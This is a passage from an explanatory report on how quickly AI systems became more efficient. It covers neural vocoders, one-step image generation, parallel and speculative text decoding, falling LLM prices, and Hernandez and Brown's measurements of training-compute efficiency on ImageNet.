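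In 2025 some researchers gave up speed for other goals. *Real-Time Streaming Mel Vocoding with Generative Flow Matching* (2025) presents MelFlow, which refines its output in several steps and generates speech while the input is still arriving. Each step takes 2.71 milliseconds on a laptop GPU and each frame lasts 16 milliseconds, so there is time for five steps. The sound is better with 25 steps, but the system is then too slow to run in real time. HiFi-GAN and Vocos remained in use as baselines, for example in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025), which covers music and singing as well as speech.

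### Which speeds are comparable

| System | Hardware | Speed (real time = 1) | MOS | MOS of recordings in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Voice, 40 layers (February 2017) | Intel server processor | 0.67 | 3.94 | 4.45 |
| Parallel WaveNet (November 2017) | P100 GPU | 21 | 4.41 | – |
| WaveRNN (February 2018) | P100 GPU | 4 | 4.37 | – |
| WaveRNN for phones (February 2018) | Snapdragon 835 | 1.2–1.3 (estimate) | 4.33 | – |
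| LPCNet (October 2018) | one iPhone 6 core | about 1 | – | – |
| WaveGlow (November 2018) | V100 GPU | 24 | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| MelGAN (October 2019) | GTX 1080 Ti GPU | 113 | 3.61 | 4.52 |
| HiFi-GAN V1 (October 2020) | V100 GPU | 168 | 4.36 | 4.45 |
| HiFi-GAN V3 (October 2020) | V100 GPU | 1,187 | 4.05 | 4.45 |
| Vocos (June 2023) | – | over 10 times waveform vocoders | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| MelFlow, 5 steps (September 2025) | RTX 4080 laptop GPU | 1.2 | – | – |

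Few rows in the table are comparable. The speeds of Parallel WaveNet and WaveRNN are, because both ran on the same type of chip at the same sampling rate. The speeds of WaveGlow and HiFi-GAN are also comparable. Hardware makes a large difference. Kong and colleagues ran MelGAN on a V100 and measured 646 times real time, nearly six times the speed in the table. MOS is comparable only within one test. Siuzdak's listeners gave Vocos 3.62, HiFi-GAN 3.54 and real recordings only 3.81, while HiFi-GAN's 4.36 comes from a different test.

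The most useful comparison is the one by Kong and colleagues, who tested several systems on one V100 with one group of listeners.

| System | Samples per second | Speed (real time = 1) | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, open-source version | 70 | 0.003 | 4.02 |
| WaveGlow | 501,000 | 23 | 3.81 |
| MelGAN | 14,238,000 | 646 | 3.79 |
| HiFi-GAN V1 | 3,701,000 | 168 | 4.36 |
| HiFi-GAN V3 | 26,169,000 | 1,187 | 4.05 |
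| Recordings | – | – | 4.45 |

In this test, MelGAN was 28 times faster than WaveGlow, which had appeared 11 months earlier, and had almost the same MOS. A year later, HiFi-GAN V3 was less than twice as fast as MelGAN, but its MOS was 0.26 points higher. No single exponential fits a year with almost no gain in speed, a year with a gain of 11 to 28 times, and a year in which most of the gain was in quality.

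HiFi-GAN V3 and the open-source WaveNet have nearly the same MOS, so comparing their speeds is a fair way to measure the total gain. HiFi-GAN V3 is about 370,000 times faster. Over the 49 months since WaveNet's publication, that is a doubling time of 2.6 months, so the millionfold gain was nearly reached, about two years late. But this WaveNet is even slower than DeepMind's standard version. Compared with the well-written WaveNet code that ran at 8,000 samples a second, the gain is about 3,300-fold and the doubling time is 4.2 months, although that code ran on an older chip. Starting from Parallel WaveNet in November 2017, the gain is 52-fold and the doubling time is 6.1 months, and some of that gain is due to the newer chip.

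### The ceiling on listeners' ratings

In most of these tests, the vocoder has to reproduce a real recording from its mel-spectrogram. A perfect vocoder would return the original, so the recordings' score is in effect the maximum. WaveNet scored 0.34 points below human speech in 2016. HiFi-GAN V1 scored 0.09 points below it in 2020, with margins of error of 0.07 for the vocoder and 0.06 for the recordings. A later system could improve on HiFi-GAN V1 by at most about 0.09 points in that test, however much better it was technically.

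In Siuzdak's test, four vocoders near such a ceiling scored between 3.54 and 3.64 across 1,560 ratings, with margins of error of about 0.15. BigVGAN, a GAN vocoder that its developers trained for many kinds of sound, scored highest. A chart of MOS over time would flatten here even if research did not slow, because scores could not rise any further.

Researchers can instead use automatic measures, which compare the output with the recording or predict a listener's rating. These still show differences between the systems. On PESQ, for example, Vocos scored 3.70 and HiFi-GAN 3.09. But Valin and Skoglund warn that PESQ can't adequately judge neural vocoders, and automatic scores do conflict with listeners' judgments. Siuzdak's listeners heard no significant difference between Vocos and BigVGAN, whereas *Learning Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (2025) concludes from automatic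 scores that vocoders of Vocos's type were still notably worse than BigVGAN. MelFlow's advantage over HiFi-GAN in September 2025 also rests on automatic scores. It scored better on most of them but worse on two when limited to five steps.

### When more speed stops mattering

Speed has no such maximum, but past some point a faster system is no more useful to a listener. Parallel WaveNet runs at 21 times real time, so it generates a ten-second sentence in about half a second. HiFi-GAN V1 takes 0.06 seconds and V3 takes 0.008, and few listeners would notice the difference in speed between those two.

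Faster synthesis is still useful on small devices. On a laptop processor without a GPU, HiFi-GAN V1 runs at only 1.4 times real time and V3 at 13. *Neural Speech Synthesis on a Shoestring* (2022) improved LPCNet so that low-power devices could produce high-quality speech. Speed also lowers costs for anyone generating speech in bulk. A million hours of audio would take about 6,000 GPU-hours with V1 and about 840 with V3.

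Even there, a faster vocoder helps only as long as the vocoder takes up much of the total time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on a whole system when one part that takes a share p of the time becomes s times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the vocoder takes 90% of the time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9, because the other parts still take 10% of the original time. The vocoder then accounts for less than 1% of the remaining time, so a second thousandfold speedup would raise the total only from 9.9 to 10.0. A forecaster who tracked only the vocoder would count a millionfold gain, even though users would see a tenfold one.

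Baidu met this limit in practice two systems later. With standard software, the new system answered about one request per second. *Deep Voice 3* (2017) describes custom GPU code that raised this to 115, enough for ten million requests a day on one P100. That code ran the network that converts text into a description of the sound. The conventional vocoder, which ran on 20 processor cores, could already handle more than 115 requests per second, so a faster one would not have increased the number of requests the system could answer.

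### Prosody, new voices and conversation

Arık and colleagues concluded in early 2017 that the main barrier to natural speech was already predicting pitch and duration, rather than the vocoder, and that they had made no meaningful progress on it. Their WaveNet variant had a MOS of 3.94 when given pitch and timing from real recordings. The score fell to 2.76 when another network predicted the pitch, and to 2.00 when it also predicted how long each sound should last. Pitch and duration make up much of prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The near-perfect score of HiFi-GAN V1 does not measure prosody, because the recordings supplied it.

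Another part of the problem was how much speech a system needs from a new speaker. In 2018 Google researchers found that their Tacotron model, which converts text into spectrograms, could not produce intelligible speech after training on 24 minutes of recordings. Two years later, the anonymous developer of the website 15.ai said that 15 seconds were enough to clone a voice, and in 2024 OpenAI described a system that needed the same amount. That is about a hundredth of the amount that had been too little for Tacotron. The figures don't share a baseline, however, because the newer systems first learn from many other speakers, so the total amount of training data could grow even as the recordings needed per voice fell.

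For live conversation, the delay before the first sound matters more than the speed over a whole sentence. A vocoder that generates an entire utterance at once has to wait for all of the input. It can start sooner if it works in short blocks, but each block has a fixed overhead, so shorter blocks mean less speech per second of computing. Prenger and colleagues had already noticed that this overhead slowed WaveGlow down on short utterances. Ranking vocoders by their speed on long recordings therefore does not show which are best suited to live conversation. *Comparative Analysis of Fast and High-Fidelity Neural Vocoders for Low-Latency Streaming Synthesis* (2025) examines the trade-off for HiFi-GAN, Vocos and two other vocoders, using 10-millisecond frames.

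Many current systems use a language model to handle both prosody and new voices. An audio codec, a program that compresses sound, converts speech into a sequence of tokens, or numbered units. The language model receives the text and a short sample of a voice, and predicts the tokens one at a time. The codec's decoder replaces the vocoder and turns the tokens into a waveform. Generation is autoregressive again, as in the first WaveNet, but takes perhaps tens or hundreds of steps per second of speech instead of 16,000.

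Each step can take far more computation, though. A network needs about two operations per weight at each step. A language model with 1 billion weights that generates 50 tokens for each second of speech would therefore need 2 × 1 billion × 50, or 100 billion operations per second of speech, about 36 times as many as LPCNet and more than twice as many as Parallel WaveNet. With 7 billion weights it would need 700 billion, about half as many as the slow WaveNet that DeepMind replaced in 2017. Developers accept the extra computation because the language model also determines how a sentence should sound, whereas a vocoder relies on other parts of the system for that.

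## Faster generation of images and text: whether the speedup carried over

Van den Oord and colleagues expected their method to speed up other generators about as much as it had sped up WaveNet. Images and text are a good test of this because the leading generators of both work through long sequences of steps. By 2026, researchers had cut image generation from hundreds of steps to one, with no loss on the standard measure of quality. Text generators had gained far less, and most still produced one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

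### Why diffusion models take many steps

Diffusion models generate all the pixels of an image at once, but they do so many times over. To train one, researchers mix images with random noise in different proportions, and the network learns to separate the two. In a common version, a partly noisy image is

z = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1 and ends with an image at t = 0. At each step the network estimates the velocity v, the rate at which z changes with t, and the computer moves z a short distance Δ:

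new z = z − Δ × v(z, t)

The steps have to be short because a very noisy image is consistent with many clean ones. The network's best estimate is the average of these, which is blurry. After a short step, fewer clean images remain plausible, so the estimate changes. The path from noise to image is therefore curved, and one long step in the initial direction would miss the final image.

An influential diffusion model by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) took 1,000 steps to generate an image. DiT, a 2022 model that researchers still use as a baseline, takes 250. Each of DiT's steps runs the network twice, once with the requested category and once without it, to strengthen the effect of the request, so one image takes 500 runs.

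Researchers usually measure quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts real and generated images into lists of features, and FID compares the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together. A lower score is better, and zero means both sets have the same average and covariance.

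### From 500 network runs to one

Salimans and Ho introduced progressive distillation in 2021. A student model learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, and then becomes the teacher of the next student. Eleven rounds reduce 8,192 steps to 4. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, their four-step model had an FID of 3.0 and their one-step model 9.1 (lower is better), so the last two halvings made the images much worse.

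Consistency models, which Song and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2023, jump from any point on the path to its end. The model is trained to produce the same image from two neighboring points on the same path. The correct answer is known at the clean end, and training extends it back, point by point, to pure noise. With one step, consistency models reached an FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10.

*Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) dispenses with the teacher. Its network, MeanFlow, estimates the average velocity u between two times r and t, instead of the velocity at one instant. With the right average, a single step is exact:

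image = noise − u(noise, 0, 1)

Calculating the average directly would require following the whole path. The researchers avoid this with an identity that follows from the definition of an average:

u = v − (t − r) × du/dt

The right-hand side of the equation depends only on the velocity at one point and the rate at which the network's output changes there, so the network can learn from ordinary images and noise.

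The table gives results for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, where the model receives one of 1,000 categories and generates a matching image.

| System | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiT (2022) | 500 | 2.27 |
| SiT (2024) | 500 | 2.06–2.15 |
| Shortcut, best with one run before MeanFlow | 1 | 10.60 |
| MeanFlow (May 2025) | 1 | 3.43 |
| MeanFlow (May 2025) | 2 | 2.20 |
| Improved MeanFlow (December 2025) | 1 | 1.72 |
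| W-Flow (May 2026) | 1 | 1.29 |
| CrossFlow (June 2026) | 1 | 1.62 |

MeanFlow matched DiT with two runs but not with one. *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) describes how the remaining gap closed. In a small version of the model, a better training objective lowered the FID from 6.17 to 5.68, a more flexible way of strengthening the request lowered it to 4.57, and changing how the network receives the category lowered it to 4.09. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) presents W-Flow, whose smallest version had an FID of 1.52 with 133 million weights.

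From DiT to Improved MeanFlow, the number of model runs needed to generate an image fell 500-fold in about three years, halving every 4 months. Most of WaveNet's speedup came from using the chip more fully. But a diffusion model already processes all pixels in parallel, so running it fewer times also saves arithmetic, which lowers costs as well as latency.

The gain for a whole image is less than 500-fold. Most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, with 48 times fewer numbers, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels. If the decoder takes as much compute as two runs of the main network, the total falls from the equivalent of 502 runs to 3, a factor of 167. *CrossFlow* (2026) produces pixels directly, without a separate decoder. Its FID of 1.62 is worse than W-Flow's but better than DiT's.

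Working in pixels can also break a method that otherwise works. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compares a network that predicts the image with one that predicts the average velocity. At 64 × 64 pixels the two were equally good, with FIDs of 3.80 and 3.82. At 256 × 256 the image-predicting network scored 9.56, while the velocity-predicting network failed completely, scoring 164.89. Even within image generation, a method that worked at one size did not work at a larger one without changes.

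FID can also miss a defect in a single picture because it compares sets of images. W-Flow's training uses features from one pretrained network, and FID measures distance in the features of another, so FID may overstate W-Flow's quality relative to DiT. A category label is a much simpler request than a long written prompt, so the ImageNet results don't establish a 500-fold gain for commercial image generators.

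### Why language models still write one token at a time

Most language models are autoregressive, like the original WaveNet. They also train in parallel but generate their output sequentially, producing tokens instead of audio samples.

For a single user, this leaves the chip as idle as WaveNet did. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, and a chip reads 3.5 trillion bytes and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip must read all the weights for every token, which takes 40 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes 0.14 milliseconds. More than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused, so a parallel generator could in principle be much faster.

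Generating several tokens at once is difficult because they have to fit together. Suppose the next two words should be "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time. A generator that picks both words at once and independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Autoregressive models avoid this by choosing the first word before the second.

Parallel WaveNet coordinates its samples through shared noise. The same approach is harder to train for text. Audio samples lie on a scale, so the computer can calculate how a slightly higher or lower sample would change the probability that the teacher assigns to it, and adjust the student accordingly. Van den Oord and colleagues note that this part of the training signal disappears if the teacher treats the possible values as separate categories. Tokens are separate categories, since a token such as "York" has no slightly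 higher or lower value.

Small errors also matter less in speech than in text, because an error in one audio sample adds a little noise, while one wrong token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Parallel WaveNet received the words, pitch and timing as inputs, which determined much of its output, whereas a language model given an open question has to produce one of many good answers with different wording.

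Researchers ran into these problems in 2017. Van den Oord and colleagues compare their method with a parallel translation system that Gu and colleagues had just published. That system needed an extra dataset for training and a separate program to determine how many words each source word should produce. It also relied on an autoregressive model to rescore its translations, whereas Parallel WaveNet needed its teacher only during training.

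### Speculative decoding and diffusion language models

The most direct way to use the idle capacity is speculative decoding, which keeps the autoregressive model and adds a small, fast one:

1. The small model drafts several tokens in sequence.
2. The large model calculates the probability of every drafted token in a single pass, as WaveNet's teacher does with a finished waveform.
3. The computer accepts each token in turn with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for it and q the small model's. At the first rejection it draws a replacement from the large model's corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft.

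This rule gives the output exactly the same distribution as the large model's own, so quality does not suffer. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a token. If it accepts each with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.4. Even an endless draft would give only 5, because the large model eventually rejects a token. The time spent drafting reduces the gain further.

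Leviathan, Kalman and Matias reported speedups of 2 to 3 times when they introduced speculative decoding in 2022. EAGLE-3, a 2025 refinement, reached up to 6.5 times. But when its developers served 64 requests at once, total output was only 1.38 times as high, because the other requests already used much of the capacity that would otherwise have been idle. The method mainly reduces latency for each user, and a busy provider gains much less in total output.

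Diffusion language models depart further from autoregression. They start with a row of blanks, predict all the missing tokens at once, keep the most probable ones and repeat. Using fewer rounds is faster but produces more mismatched combinations like "New Angeles", and with many rounds the models lose their speed advantage. Inception Labs reported in 2025 that its Mercury Coder models were up to 10 times faster than autoregressive models built for speed, at comparable quality. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and it concerns programming, where the next tokens are often predictable.

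Kou and colleagues (2024) tested almost the same technique on text as had been used on images. Their consistency language models, or "CLLMs", guess a whole block of tokens, then correct all of them in parallel until nothing changes. They are trained to jump to the final version from any earlier guess, just as a consistency model for images jumps to the end of the path. *‘knowledge distillation’ directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern, lists CLLMs together with Parallel WaveNet, progressive distillation and consistency models. Kou and colleagues measured speedups of 2.4 to 3.4 times, far less than the speedups of hundreds of times that one-step generation achieved for images.

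In some cases, better hardware has sped up text generation more than parallel generation has. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay by Gwern, discusses a demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task 20 times faster. Gwern argues that combining many known techniques could cut the same task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, another 150-fold gain. This is a guess about systems nobody has built.

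### How fast the price has fallen

Language models have become much cheaper to run, even though most still generate text token by token. Estimates of the annual fall in cost at fixed performance range from less than twofold to 900-fold.

The highest estimates come from Epoch AI, which tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks. In March 2023, a million tokens from a model with GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50. By December 2024, they cost $0.12. Fitting an exponential to the prices in between gives a 40-fold fall per year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the median fall was 50-fold per year, rising to 200-fold when Epoch AI excluded models from before 2024.

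In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell much more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year. They calculated the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used. Among the most cost-effective models, this price fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold for AIME, a mathematics test. For SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, it fell 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90% confidence interval runs from a slight rise in price to a 32-fold fall.

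The slowest fall in price is in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), whose index covers January 2025 to July 2026. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. Half of the change came in February and September 2025, when new models went on sale, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Price measured | Annual fall |
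|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | per token, cheapest model at a fixed score | 50-fold (median) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 to early 2025 | same | 200-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | per benchmark run, most cost-effective models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | per token, all models on sale | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | same | per completed task | none established |

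### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the difference comes from turning short periods into annual rates. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond fell 33-fold in seven and a half months, from $6.00 to $0.18. Epoch AI fitted a trend to four prices from that period and got an annual rate of 400-fold. That rate describes a full year only if the price kept falling at the same speed, and Epoch AI is unsure whether the fastest trends will persist.

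The measured rate of price decline also depends on the chosen level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI sets a new threshold whenever a model beats all earlier ones, so each of its series begins when that level of performance is new and expensive. A series that starts years later leaves out the steepest part of the fall.

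The number of tokens used per answer is a third cause, though the size of its effect is disputed. Reasoning models use many more tokens per answer, so a task can become more expensive even as each token becomes cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues give this as a main reason why their estimate is lower. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models and checked six of its trends against the cost of running the whole test. The largest gap was between 200-fold and 400-fold, so token use explains little of the speed Epoch AI measured, though it matters more for later models.

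Zhu also asks a different question. Suppose a new model at $1 matches an old one at $10, and both stay on sale. The cheapest price for that performance has fallen tenfold, but an index of everything on sale falls by less because it still includes the $10 model. The cheapest price better reflects what technology makes possible, while the index better reflects prices across the market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, likewise found slow declines when he grouped models by market tier. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, while flagship prices showed almost no trend.

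Zhu's figure depends on how the index measures capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor its scale showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged. But under two of the three statistical treatments, it lowered the annual fall by 0.40 to 0.51 log units, about as much as the main estimate of 0.51.

The evidence on the price per task is weaker still. The abstract of the August version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that this price had stopped falling. In the November revision, Zhu concludes only that the data do not establish a decline. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to all earlier months, and the data cover 14 of the 87 most cost-effective models in a study by Emberson and Roodman (2026). Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a task has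 fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Zhu's data are too limited to contradict that estimate.

### What better methods contributed

Algorithmic progress explains only part of the fall in prices. To isolate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and whose prices competition should keep close to cost, and then divided out the improvement in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year for the most cost-effective models, a doubling time of 7.6 months. When they included all open models, the same calculation gave a 1.9-fold gain on AIME and none on GPQA Diamond.

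Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks, by contrast, became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, holding the price constant removes about half of the measured progress among cost-effective models.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason why prices fell fastest for high scores. The student in this case is a smaller language model that still writes one token at a time, so distillation reduces the arithmetic but not the number of sequential steps. Van den Oord and colleagues were right that their approach would be useful well beyond speech, because other generators were also slowed by working in sequence. But the size of the gain depended on whether the steps could be merged without making the output worse. Anyone who expected WaveNet's thousandfold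 speedup to carry over to text would have overestimated the gain from parallel generation by a factor of a hundred or more.

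## Image classification: 44 times less training compute in seven years

The speedups in speech and image generation applied to running trained models. Hernandez and Brown instead measured how the compute needed to train models for a single task changed over seven years. At least one forecast of AI timelines has since used their 16-month doubling time for training efficiency as a starting point.

The task is to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. In a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs learned from about 1.2 million of these images and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. An answer counts towards top-5 accuracy if the correct category is among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, about 11 points ahead of its rivals, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

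### Counting operations up to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown set their threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level that an open-source version of AlexNet reaches after 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. The original paper reported 83.0%, but some papers of the time tested their networks differently. For each later network, Hernandez and Brown found the epoch in which it first matched AlexNet and counted the operations up to that point. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. The totals for the oldest and the newest network are therefore

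- AlexNet: 3 × 0.77 billion operations × 1.28 million images × 90 epochs = 2.7 × 10¹⁷
- EfficientNet-b0: 3 × 0.39 billion operations × 1.28 million images × 4 epochs = 6.0 × 10¹⁵

and their ratio is 44. Hernandez and Brown trained 15 networks themselves and got the EfficientNet figures from its developers. Six networks, counting AlexNet, held the record for the least compute at some point. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of such records, and the last column applies the doubling-time formula to each step.

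| Record holder | Date | Epochs | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet | Doubling time since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 | 13 months |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 | 47 months |
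| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 | 13 months |

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed more operations per image than AlexNet but far fewer passes over the training data, while ShuffleNet mostly reduced the operations per image. Several more accurate networks never held the record for least training compute. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the threshold. ResNet-50 needed nearly twice as much as GoogLeNet, although a ResNet won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained human.

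Small choices in the method had large effects. Networks usually train with a step size that drops sharply at set times, and many of them passed AlexNet's accuracy right after the first drop, in epoch 31. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the step size gradually instead, the measured efficiency of the newer networks often rose two- to fourfold, with little change in their final accuracy. The result also depends on the baseline. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold. That would lengthen the doubling time only from about 15 months to 17, because such errors affect a seven-year average much less than a one-year average.

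OpenAI compared the result with an 11-fold gain from hardware over the same years. It calculated this figure by assuming that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, as in the classic form of Moore's law. Over seven years, that gives 2^3.5, or about 11. OpenAI acknowledged that the actual trend had recently slowed, so the gain from algorithms may have been more than four times the gain from hardware.

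### Which innovations contributed

Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to five changes:

- Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections between layers, which saves operations. GoogLeNet's developers named it as their main inspiration, and their network alone brought a 4.3-fold gain.
- Batch normalization keeps the values inside a network in a similar range during training. Its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy 14-fold. Hernandez and Brown made a few attempts to train a ShuffleNet without it, and the network did not learn.
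- Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use them.
- Appropriate scaling means choosing a network size that suits the target. ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be for AlexNet's accuracy, and shrinking it gave a 2.1-fold gain.
- Architecture search lets a program try out many designs. EfficientNet's developers give it much of the credit for their network, which was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet v2.

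Multiplying the four available figures gives 228, about five times the total gain, so the individual gains must overlap or depend on the conditions in which researchers measured them. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations and relied mostly on claims by each network's developers, who have an incentive to stress what is new in their work. The count also covers only the final training run, not the architecture search, which can take much more compute than training the winning design.

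### Faster rates for translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown also collected every other comparison for which they could find enough data.

| Task | Baseline and new system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b1 | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
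| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, Rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The ImageNet comparison uses a higher threshold, 92.9% top-5 accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown were surprised that the doubling time was so close to AlexNet's. The agreement is looser than it appears, because a tenfold gain in four years implies a doubling time of 14 months, not 17. OpenAI's list of records gives 17 teraflop/s-days (days of computing at a trillion operations per second) for the earlier network and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23. But the 0.75 figure is almost certainly too low, because EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 epochs, which would take 1.2 teraflop/s-days even with the smaller EfficientNet-b0.

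Both translation gains are measured up to the Transformer, the network design that most language models now use, so they are not independent evidence of a fast trend. For the 61-fold gain, Hernandez and Brown estimated that Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The Transformer matched its accuracy about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The Seq2Seq baseline combined the predictions of several models, known as an ensemble, so it used a lot of compute for its accuracy.

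In Go, AlphaZero's full training run took an estimated 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so it needed about 8 times less compute to reach the same level. Whether this gain took one year depends on which AlphaZero publication is counted. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, and DeepMind posted the AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), that December. Counting two months instead of a year shortens the efficiency doubling time from four months to about three weeks.

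The Dota 2 figure hardly measures improvement in the method. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at this team video game in 2019, trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the network, the settings and the supported parts of the game. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports 770 petaflop/s-days of compute for OpenAI Five and 150 for Rerun. The developers say Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run. Most of the fivefold reduction therefore came from repeating a solution instead of searching for one. At that rate, training compute would fall by a factor of about 25,000 in a year.

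Short periods tend to exaggerate the rate because researchers usually calculate a gain just after a new system has beaten an old one, so the period includes the latest jump but not the wait for the next. In the ImageNet records, the doubling time is 3 months if measured between MobileNet and ShuffleNet v1, but 47 months if measured between the two versions of ShuffleNet.

Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota rates come from single research groups over short periods and belong to "a different regime". They still count these rates as evidence of fast progress, since a gain remains even if the pace drops afterwards. Another threefold gain in Go over the next five years would have kept its average ahead of image classification. This argument is fair for AlphaZero but weaker for Rerun, whose developers could save the compute used for exploration only once. The 61-fold gain in translation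 is better evidence because it covers three years and the work of different research groups.

### What an AlexNet threshold cannot count

Hernandez and Brown thought similar rates of efficiency gain were more likely on tasks that had also attracted heavy investment and seen large progress. The techniques behind the 44-fold gain are not specific to photographs, but Hernandez and Brown thought they might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks.

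Hernandez and Brown also believed that the figure understates progress on image classification, because the series begins with AlexNet and so leaves out its 11-point lead in 2012. Nobody has measured how much compute an older method would have needed to match AlexNet. As a similar case, they suggested that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily take 1,000 times as much compute or more. For brute-force search, a still older method, the ratio would be astronomical.

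These larger factors are guesses, and a ratio against a system that nobody could build means little as a rate. But the underlying point is sound. The best contest error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017, and counting the operations needed to reach 79.1% accuracy captures that improvement only where it also reduced the compute needed for the early part of training.

### A statistical estimate of nine months

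Instead of choosing one threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a curve to more than 100 published models with different accuracies, amounts of compute and training sets. They based its form on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. Apart from random noise, the formula is

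accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(training images)

Accuracy here is top-1, which counts only the model's best guess. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so a model needs both enough effective compute (C) and enough effective data (D) to be accurate. If a 2019 model is more accurate than a 2015 model that used the same compute and images, the difference enters the formula through the year, which stands for better algorithms.

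The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute. A year of algorithmic progress raises C by 0.159, while a doubling of compute raises it by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as a doubling of compute every 0.107 / 0.159 years, or about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled versions of their data and got an average of 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

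The formula assumes a constant rate of improvement, so the result is not evidence that progress was steady. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too little data, most of it from later years, to estimate a separate rate for each year.

### Dividing the credit between algorithms, compute and data

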